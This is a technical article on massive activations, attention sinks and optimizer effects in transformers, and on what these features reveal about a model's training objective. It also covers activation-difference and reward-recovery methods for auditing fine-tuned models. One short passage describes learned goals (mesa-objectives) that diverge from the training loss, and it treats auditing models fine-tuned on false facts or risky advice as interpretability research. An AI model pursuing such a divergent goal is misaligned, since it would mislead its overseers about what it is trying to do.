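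Muon is another optimizer without preferred axes, at least for weight matrices. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), it averages the gradient matrix into $M$ and then takes approximately the step

$$-\eta\,(MM^\top)^{-1/2} M$$

If we rotate $M$, Muon's step rotates with it. But developers usually use Adam alongside it for embeddings and biases, so Adam's axes can still influence the hidden states.

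In the largest such experiment, Park and colleagues used Muon to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which developed no extreme outliers. But Su and colleagues explain in their survey that the recipe made two other changes, one of them an RMSNorm with a single scale factor, and that Muon alone didn't reduce the outliers enough. So the result doesn't show that Adam was the only cause.

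The studies disagree about whether a new optimizer is enough, and they also differ in several other ways:

| Study | Model | New optimizer | Scale factors in normalization | Other change | Outliers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2, 130 million | OrthoAdam | One | None | Mainly on the first token |
| Kaul and colleagues | Llama-style, 130 million | OrthoAdam | One | None | Nearly all |
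| Kaul and colleagues | GPT-2, 130 million | OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | Modified softmax | Large |
| He and colleagues | OPT, 125 million | SOAP | One per coordinate | None | Small, averaged over tokens |
| Park and colleagues | 1.4 billion | Muon | One | One further change | None extreme |

The results in the third and fourth rows conflict most clearly. SOAP may do better than OrthoAdam because its rotation follows the gradients, or the measure used by He and colleagues may miss some of what remains on the first token. Measuring the first token separately in the SOAP-trained model would help distinguish these explanations. All these models are small by current standards. Kimi K2 would allow a test at a much larger scale, since its developers pre-trained it with a variant of Muon and it has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion at a time.

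### Size and use come apart

The optimizer's settings also affect outliers. AdamW subtracts a small fraction of each weight at every step, in addition to Adam's usual update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this weight decay. The decay term shrinks all weights in the same proportion, so it has no preferred axes. We expect it to change the size of the outliers, but not to align them with coordinates by itself.

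Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the settings of AdamW in the seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model they used for their architecture experiments.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
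| Twice the learning rate | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Four times the learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No reduction of the learning rate during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Much longer averaging of squared gradients | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, but fewer heads had a sink and predictions got worse. Doubling the training data had the opposite effects. The model trained on twice the data had three times the sink ratio of the model with longer averaging, though their spikes were almost equally large. The size of a massive activation is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses its sinks. This fits the earlier calculation that a spike of 520 may be large enough to give a sink a stable key.

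Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well optimization is going. The run without learning-rate decay counts against this, because it had the second-highest sink ratio in the table but no better perplexity than the run with the second-lowest sink ratio.

### How weight decay limits growth

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* follows these values through training. Most of its controlled experiments use a 51-million-parameter model trained on about two billion tokens. Outliers rarely reach the usual threshold of 100 in models this small, so the paper tracks the largest activation on the sink token instead.

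When the experimenters continued training from near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% as the learning rate decreased. This makes the figure of 12,275 for the larger model without decay harder to interpret, because ordinary activations may have grown there too, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only the largest activation.

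Stronger decay also lowered the peak of the massive activation, roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay halved it. To explain this, the paper considers the weights $w$ that write to the outlier's coordinate. If $D$ is the part of Adam's update that lengthens $w$, then

$$\frac{d\lVert w\rVert}{dt} \approx \eta\,\big(D-\lambda\lVert w\rVert\big)$$

Growth stops when $D=\lambda\lVert w\rVert$. If $D$ is inversely proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$, the peak is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, as observed. This assumption was chosen to fit the measured peaks, so the fit alone is weak support for the model. But the assumption also implies that $\lVert w\rVert$ grows as the square root of time before decay becomes important, which the experimenters observed.

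The balance doesn't explain what happens after the peak. In one run the activation shrank by about 19% even though the length of $w$ grew from 10.8 to 11.5, because the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The paper doesn't explain this decline. A decline late in training would fit the smaller spike that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found after doubling the data, but their two runs alone can't show that the spike had peaked earlier.

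Adam's division is needed to keep the outliers large. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient would make the relevant weights grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the decay rate of 0.01. After Adam's division, the growth rate exceeds the decay rate for the large coordinates but stays near zero for random ones. A weak gradient that keeps pointing the same way has a small average square, so Adam turns it into a full-sized step, as it did for the second weight in the example with gradient (100, 1).

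Chance largely determines which coordinates become outliers. The largest outlier in the 51-million-parameter model was coordinate 207 with one random seed and 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three. If a coordinate's number reflected something in the data, we would expect the same numbers to recur across seeds.

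In the main Pythia-410m run, the largest coordinates were already settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000, but they kept growing relative to the rest. The top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. At step 16,000, their effects partly overlapped. Zeroing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08. Testing them only one at a time would therefore have underestimated their combined effect.

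### A reason for large activations that lies in training

If normalization removes most of the effect of a larger spike, why does training make spikes so large? Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the answer in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at token $t$, and $a_{ts}$ the attention that token $t$ gives to the sink $s$. The gradient for the sink's value vector is then

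$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_t a_{ts}\,g_t$$

If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink 97% of their attention, it receives 970 tokens' worth of gradient, although some of this will cancel if the gradients point in different directions. Chen and Yao call the result a gradient sink. In their models, the gradients for values and keys peaked sharply at the first token, and the peak was larger for values.

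A large activation reduces this pressure. During the backward pass, RMSNorm divides the gradient by the size of the hidden state, so a token whose hidden state is ten times as large passes back about a tenth as much gradient. Measurements across tokens and layers closely matched this inverse relationship. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the reduction depends on the length of the token's whole hidden state. Removing the largest coordinate changed that length by only about 5%, and the gradient changed by a correspondingly small amount.

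To test their explanation, Chen and Yao gave the network another way to reduce the gradient. Their modification, V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2+C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a positive number learned for each head. Long value vectors hardly change. Short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink, and so does the gradient that passes back through them. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, the vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, and gradients at right angles to it shrink by the same factor.

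In models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale made the first token's hidden states clearly smaller and slightly lowered the validation loss. The sinks stayed as strong as before, or became slightly stronger in some layers. All the models used AdamW, so the optimizer alone doesn't determine how large the first token's hidden states become. Chen and Yao measured the length of the whole hidden state, so we can't tell from that measurement whether the remaining size was still concentrated in single coordinates.

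V-scale may have made the spikes smaller by changing the forward pass rather than by weakening the gradient. One proposed function of a spike is to keep the first token's content out of the heads' output. V-scale helps do this directly by shrinking value vectors that are already short, so smaller spikes may be enough. Scaling down only the gradient, without changing the forward pass, would distinguish the two explanations.

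If Chen and Yao are right, part of a massive activation's size is useful during training but not afterward. That part would be a by-product in the finished model, even in a model like LLaMA2-7B that fails without its massive activations.

### What persists without Adam's axes

There is strong evidence that Adam aligns outliers with single coordinates, although separate scale factors for each coordinate may do the same. Much of the outliers' size also depends on the optimizer's learning rate, weight decay and division by $\sqrt v$. Attention sinks depend less on the optimizer. With OrthoAdam and an ordinary softmax, the first token still got the most attention in 42.4% of cases, compared with 52.7% with Adam.

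We know less about SGD, because Kaul and colleagues trained all their SGD models with the modified softmax, which removes most sinks under any of the optimizers they tried. An SGD model with an ordinary softmax might give its first token a hidden state with a large norm and a fixed direction, but spread over so many coordinates that no threshold on single activations would detect it. Removing the component along that direction in one test, and fixing it at its average in another, would show whether the model relies on it as LLaMA2-7B relies on its four numbers.

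## What the outliers can and cannot reveal about the training objective

Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models with the same loss but different optimizers. The largest activation was 432 with Adam and 17.8 with SGD with momentum. Someone who saw only the finished models might guess that they were trained with different losses. The optimizer is only one of the factors besides the objective that can mislead anyone trying to infer the objective from learned parameters.

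### The inference problem

Training turns a loss $L$, data $D$, an architecture $A$, an optimizer with its settings $O$ and a random seed $s$ into parameters:

$$\theta = T(L, D, A, O, s)$$

We have $\theta$ and want $L$. If we knew the other four inputs and had unlimited computing power, we could rerun training with every candidate loss and check which run reproduced $\theta$. In practice we pick some feature $E$ of the parameters, such as a massive activation, and ask how probable it is under each loss:

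$$P(E \mid L) = \sum_{D,A,O,s} P(E \mid L,D,A,O,s)\,P(D,A,O,s \mid L)$$

To calculate how probable a feature is under a given loss, we have to sum over everything else we don't know about the training. If we don't know the optimizer, and the choice of optimizer can create or remove the feature, then the feature is moderately probable under every loss and is only weak evidence of which one the developers chose.

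Gu and colleagues traced attention sinks to the optimizer, the data, the loss and the architecture. Sinks are weaker at low learning rates and appear only after training on enough unique data. More weight decay strengthens them, and they disappear when attention weights are not normalized. A weak sink could therefore result from any of the four factors. The boundaries between these factors are partly a convention, since Gu and colleagues list weight decay under the loss, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues list it under optimization.

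Some differences between losses leave no trace in the trained parameters. For example, if we multiply the loss by 10, Adam's $m$ and $\sqrt v$ both grow tenfold, so every step stays the same (apart from the effects of $\epsilon$ and any gradient clipping). We therefore can't recover the scale of the loss from the parameters.

An optimizer can also have the same effect as a term in the loss. Suppose a model has two weights that start at zero and must satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$. The gradient always points along $(2,1)$, so gradient descent ends at $(2,1)$. Adam moves both weights by equal amounts and ends at $(5/3,\,5/3)$. Both solutions fit perfectly, but the first has the smallest possible sum of squares and the second has the smallest possible maximum. An observer might infer a penalty on squared weights in one case and on the largest weight in the other, but neither loss contained a penalty.

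In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one after another. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how changes to different weights interact. All the networks started from the same weights, but the one trained with Shampoo ended up with hidden states that occupied fewer dimensions. An observer who knew nothing about the optimizer might have guessed that the loss rewarded compact representations.

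Pascanu and colleagues also cite evidence that a term added to the loss can't easily reproduce the optimizer's regularizing effect. So although the loss term and the optimizer have the same effect in the two-weight example, they may leave different traces in large networks. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each optimizer does by itself.

### Training objectives and learned goals

The training objective is the loss that training minimized. A trained model may also pursue goals of its own, which need not match that loss. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called the loss the base objective and the model's own goal the mesa-objective, a term they reserved for models that themselves search for ways to achieve something.

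For example, suppose training rewards a network for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes is green. The network might learn to head for exits or to head for green things. The training objective is the same in both cases, and only a maze with an exit of another color would show which goal the network had learned.

Outliers provide evidence almost entirely about the training objective. A mechanism that lets attention heads switch off would be equally useful to a network that seeks exits and to one that seeks green things, so we can't infer from it which goal the network has, or whether it has one.

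### Why a common feature is weak evidence

To compare two candidate losses, we can write Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(L_1 \mid E)}{P(L_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(L_1)}{P(L_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L_1)}{P(E \mid L_2)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 98% of models trained with $L_1$ have massive activations, and 95% of models trained with $L_2$ do. Finding massive activations then multiplies the odds in favor of $L_1$ by 98/95, or about 1.03. If we initially thought the two losses equally likely, the probability of $L_1$ rises from 50% to 50.8%.

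The absence of massive activations would be more informative. It multiplies the odds of $L_1$ by 2/5 and lowers its probability to 28.6%, but they are absent in only 3.5% of cases. On average, checking for them provides about 0.005 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the loss.

The formula contains no term for how much the model depends on the feature. Setting LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations to zero makes the model collapse, but if models trained with a rival loss collapse in the same way, the collapse isn't evidence for either loss. This is the main reason zero ablation is a poor guide to the training objective.

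Counting several outliers separately doesn't help much either. Super weights produce massive activations, which help to produce sinks, so once we know that a model has one of them, finding the others adds little evidence. Even ten independent features with a likelihood ratio of 1.03 each would multiply the odds by only about 1.3.

### The same outliers under other losses

Vision transformers trained with different losses can have similar outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined three families. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, DINOv2 learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

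| Model | What training rewards | Massive activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Most language models examined | Predicting the next token | Yes |
| CLIP, large | Matching images and captions | Yes |
| DINOv2, large | Matching views of an image | Yes |
| DINOv2, small | Matching views of an image | No |
| MAE, base and large | Reconstructing hidden parts | No |

Massive activations occur in models trained with three different losses, so finding them doesn't reveal which of these losses a model was trained with. They also seem to serve a similar function under each loss. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two largest in CLIP to zero, ImageNet accuracy fell significantly, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

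The absence of massive activations is also ambiguous evidence about the training objective, because the large DINOv2 model has them and the small one doesn't. MAE is the best candidate for an effect of the loss, since neither of the two sizes in the table has them. But the MAE models differ from the others in more than their loss. For example, they have an extra dummy token during training, and fixing its values at their averages left accuracy unchanged at all three sizes tested. This token may already supply the constant that a massive activation would otherwise provide. An extra token can't be the whole explanation, because a DINOv2 model with register tokens still has massive activations on one of the registers.

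The large MAE model has a different kind of outlier, an outlier dimension. Its coordinate 927 is large on every token. Checking only whether a model has "outliers" would miss this difference between MAE and CLIP.

The position of the outliers is better evidence about the training objective than their presence. In CLIP and DINOv2 they appear on different patches in different images, whereas in language models they almost always include the first token. This is probably because tokens in these language models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one available at every position. Models with this restriction are usually trained to predict the next token, so an outlier on the first token is some evidence of that objective. But anyone who can run the model already knows that its architecture has this restriction, so the outlier adds little.

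Later training doesn't change the outliers much either. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared LLaMA2 and Mistral models with their chat versions and found massive activations of nearly the same size in nearly the same places. In the chat version of Mixtral, a related model, they no longer appeared at line breaks. So we can learn little from a massive activation about whether developers went on to train a model to follow instructions.

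#### Strong evidence about something else

The same outliers can be strong evidence that one model was built from another's weights. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations at coordinate 2070, and Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's developers may have started from Mistral's weights. Mixtral has massive activations at two of its 4,096 coordinates. If the coordinates were random in unrelated models, the chance that one of Mixtral's two would be 2070 would be 2/4,096, or 1 in 2,048.

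If a shared ancestor makes the match nearly certain, the likelihood ratio is about 2,000, which would raise a 1% prior probability of common ancestry to about 95%. The assumption of random coordinates fits the earlier finding that three Pythia-410m models with different seeds shared none of their top three coordinates. However, two models might also share a coordinate if they shared only their initial weights.

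An outlier that carries no content can be strong evidence of a model's ancestry even if it is nearly useless as evidence about the training objective. This is because its coordinate is arbitrary. Nothing about language favors coordinate 2070, so two models are unlikely to share it by chance.

### A loss that changes the outliers

The loss can also affect outliers directly, as in the earlier experiment that left the first positions of each text out of the loss. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran several versions of it on their seven-billion-parameter design, each with a loss that covered only a set $S$ of positions:

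$$L_S = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The model still reads the whole text, but positions outside $S$ contribute no prediction errors.

| Positions in the loss | Positions per text (approximate) | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
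| 1,024 to 4,096 | 3,072 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 4,096 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 2,048 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving the first 1,023 positions out of the loss lowered the sink ratio and made the largest activation ten times as large. This probably isn't because the model had about a quarter fewer predictions to learn from in each text, since the same pattern appeared in runs that extended the texts to 5,120 and 6,144 tokens, which had as many predictions per text as the baseline.

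The unchanged perplexity of 10.1 is less reassuring than it looks, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't state which positions it covers. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context. If the restricted model's figure covers only later positions, it isn't directly comparable with a baseline figure that covers all of them.

The reason the sink ratio fell is also uncertain, because the 64-token test texts cover only positions where the restricted models never had to predict anything. The enormous spikes may mean that heads still use the first token as a sink at positions after 1,024. Measuring the sink ratio at those positions would show whether training removed the sinks or only confined them to longer texts.

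This question matters less for inferring the training loss. If models with the restricted loss reliably have a low sink ratio on 64-token texts and ordinary models don't, the ratio helps to distinguish the losses, whatever causes the difference. The greater weakness is that each row comes from a single run.

#### Why the architecture has to be known

Causes other than a restricted loss can lower the sink ratio. Input-dependent gates reduced it to 4.5%, and attention heads with only eight dimensions reduced it to 4.1%. To see how this affects the inference, suppose 95% of models with the restricted loss have a low sink ratio, compared with 2% of ungated models with an ordinary loss. A low ratio would then favor the restricted loss by a factor of 47.5, which makes that loss 98% likely if the odds were even to start with.

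Now suppose that we don't know whether the model has gates, that half of all models do, and that 95% of gated models have a low sink ratio whatever their loss. The probability of a low ratio under the ordinary loss becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.485$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2. The probability of the restricted loss is now only 66%, although the measurement is the same.

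Looking at sinks and spikes together recovers some of the lost information. Gates and small heads lowered the largest activation to between 200 and 300, whereas the restricted losses raised it above 7,000. But training without weight decay also produced fewer sinks and larger spikes. Unknown optimizer settings are a more serious obstacle here than unknown architecture, because the files that come with a model usually show its architecture but may not record the weight decay.

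### A constant that reveals the training data

A component that hardly varies from text to text can still reveal what a model learned about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found an example of this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a game of guessing a secret word.

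They gave random web text to each model and to its version from before fine-tuning, and subtracted the hidden states in the middle layer. At token position $j$, the average difference over 10,000 texts is

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big]$$

They computed this for each of the first five positions. Averaging over unrelated texts removes what is specific to each text and leaves a constant shift.

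Minder and colleagues interpret the shift in two main ways. The first, an existing method called Patchscope, inserts the shift into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, then records which words the model predicts. For the cake model, the top words included "Culinary". The second adds a multiple of the shift to the hidden states while the model writes. They tried this on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

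To measure how much the shift reveals, they gave these results to a GPT-5-based agent that had to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. A second AI model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Broad subject right (grade 2 or higher) | Many details right (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of the shift, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Readings of the shift and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
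| Fifty questions to the models, no readings | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the tuned models use the shift. With $P$ for the projection onto the direction of $\bar\delta$, they replaced the tuned model's hidden state by

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}$$

This undoes the change along one direction and keeps the rest. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, but predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that the change along that direction is a form of overfitting. For example, if every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always giving cake-related words a higher probability.

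#### Information about the text and about the training data

This result doesn't contradict the earlier point that a constant carries no information about the current text. Write $c$ for a component's value, $X$ for the text and $M$ for the training run that produced the model. It is possible that

$$I(c; X \mid M) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(c; M) > 0$$

The constant can't distinguish between texts within one model because it is the same for all of them, but it varies between models with their training data, so comparing it across models can reveal something about that data. Some outlier dimensions push the model toward common words, which is a milder example of the same effect.

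Mean ablation can't detect whether a component's constant shift reflects the subject of the training data. If a model trained on text about cakes had a constant shift toward cake-related words, fixing that shift at its average would leave the model still leaning toward them. When mean ablation does no damage, we can conclude only that the model doesn't need the component to carry information about the *current* text.

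A massive activation and a fine-tuning shift may both be constant, but what they reveal depends on what determines them. The subject of the data determines the direction of the shift, while the location of a massive activation depends largely on the random seed.

#### Where the trace disappears

The method needs a version of the model from before fine-tuning, but not necessarily the one immediately before. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten models by subtracting the hidden states of the base model, which had not been trained to chat. The agent did about as well, even though the difference now also included the effects of chat training.

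The narrowness of the fine-tuning data matters more. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts greatly reduced the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting tested, although some models had also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method therefore works best on artificial test models and reveals much less about the training of ordinary chatbots.

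Minder and colleagues' agent mainly identifies the subject of the finetuning data, though they describe it as identifying the "finetuning objective". The models learned from example texts, presumably with the usual next-token loss. In the notation above, the shift reveals $D$ rather than $L$.

### Recovering a reward from behavior

Other researchers try to recover the objective from a model's outputs. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied it to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective.

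They then paired non-toxic outputs $o^+$ from the trained model with toxic outputs $o^-$ from the original one, and looked for a reward that scores the first higher:

$$\hat R(o) = w\cdot h(o) + b, \qquad \hat R(o^+) > \hat R(o^-)$$

Here $h(o)$ is the original model's hidden state for the output. A coordinate with the same value for every output cancels when we subtract the two rewards, so a constant outlier does not affect which output scores higher.

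The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or not with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. Both did slightly better than the classifier that had served as the true reward. This is good for filtering toxic text, but it also means that the recovered rewards are not copies of the original. The experimenters had also decided in advance to look for toxicity. An auditor who didn't know what a model had been rewarded for would have a harder task.

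Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions performed similarly well but scored sentences differently, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The researchers see this as a strength because the alternatives could reflect different human preferences, but it is a limitation for anyone who wants to know which reward the developers used.

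#### Why behavior leaves the reward open

In this kind of training, developers usually reward a model while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, write the objective as an expected reward minus $\beta$ times the distance between the two models, measured by KL divergence. If training reached the exact maximum for prompt $p$, the trained model would be

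$$\pi(o \mid p) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)\,e^{R(o)/\beta}}{Z(p)}$$

where $Z(p)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For two replies to the same prompt, this gives

$$R(o_1) - R(o_2) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(o_1 \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_1 \mid p)} - \log\frac{\pi(o_2 \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_2 \mid p)}\right]$$

If training tripled the probability of one reply and left the other unchanged, the first received about $1.1\beta$ more reward. Without knowing $\beta$, we can't tell a strong reward with a strong penalty from a weak reward with a weak penalty. We also need the reference model, much as Minder and colleagues need the original one. In practice, training stops short of the maximum, so the optimizer affects the reward we infer here too.

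Bou and colleagues try to measure the remaining ambiguity instead of choosing a single reward. They start with a broad probability distribution over the weights $w$ and update it in several rounds on pairs of outputs. If the distribution stays broad, many rewards fit the behavior. They treat a steady narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

That evidence is weaker than it seems. In the standard Gaussian approximation, each pair of outputs adds a term proportional to

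$$(h(o^+)-h(o^-))\,(h(o^+)-h(o^-))^\top$$

to the inverse of the distribution's covariance. This term can narrow the distribution but never widen it, even if the pairs are mislabeled. The narrowing therefore shows that the data constrain the weights, but not that the weights are close to the true reward. It also doesn't affect directions in which the paired outputs never differ.

As a stronger check, Bou and colleagues propose retraining the original model with the recovered reward and comparing it with a model trained on the true reward. If the two models behaved the same way, the recovered reward would be useful in practice. But if two rewards produce the same behavior, we can't use this check to determine which one the developers used.

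The paper also uses "objective" in both senses. It describes its method as recovering a model's "true training objective" and verifying what models are "truly trying to achieve". The experiments can support the first claim, within the limits above, because the true reward is known. The second claim needs more evidence, because a reward can summarize a model's outputs without the model representing or pursuing that reward.

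| Evidence | What an observer needs | What it can reveal | Main ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in the trained model | Weights, architecture and optimizer settings | Sometimes a feature of the loss, such as which positions it covers | Other causes produce similar outliers |
| Change from the original model | Both models' activations | The subject of narrow fine-tuning | Mixed or broad data hide the trace |
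| Outputs | Outputs from before and after training | A reward that would explain the change | Many rewards explain it equally well |

### Classifying one outlier

Taking the questions in a fixed order makes it easier to decide what an outlier shows about training. The massive activations of LLaMA2-13B are a good test case because they all occur on the first token.

1. Describe the outlier exactly. In LLaMA2-13B there are two massive activations, at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token, and they first appear in layer 4. We should also look for related outliers. Earlier researchers found an unusually large normalization weight at coordinate 2100 and reported that zeroing it ruins the model. The matching coordinate suggests one mechanism, so this shouldn't count as independent evidence.

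2. Zero the outlier and measure the damage. LLaMA2-13B collapses, so it depends on these activations. If zeroing had done nothing, we would need to repeat it in every layer before calling the outlier a by-product.

3. Fix the outlier at its average and test several kinds of text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that perplexity stayed the same not only on Wikipedia but also on web text (7.22) and books (7.16). The variation therefore makes no measurable difference to predictions. The position can't carry information about the text either, since it is always the first.

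4. If fixing the average does cause damage, use counterfactual ablation to find out whether the variation represents a particular property or is only a control signal. LLaMA2-13B doesn't need this step.

5. Ask whether the constant itself reflects the training data. The best test would be to train models of the same design on different data and with different seeds, and see which change moves the outlier. For LLaMA2-13B we have only indirect evidence. The coordinates of such outliers changed with the seed in Pythia-410m, and LLaMA2-13B's own massive activations stayed nearly the same after chat training. Neither result suggests that they encode a subject, but neither rules it out.

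6. Work out the outlier's function and see whether another component can take it over. The spikes give heads a nearly constant key and value, which many heads use to switch off. Explicit attention biases replaced the massive activations in GPT-2 but not in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The best classification for LLaMA2-13B is a generic mechanism that probably depends on the design, although the retraining evidence comes from other models.

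7. Compare losses last, with the architecture, data and optimizer held as fixed as possible. The presence of massive activations barely distinguishes between losses, since they also occur in CLIP and DINOv2. Their size could in principle indicate which positions the loss covered. But doubling the training data roughly halved the largest activation in the seven-billion-parameter experiments, so LLaMA2-13B's value of about 1,278 means little by itself. To interpret it, we would need a second model with the same training recipe and a different loss.
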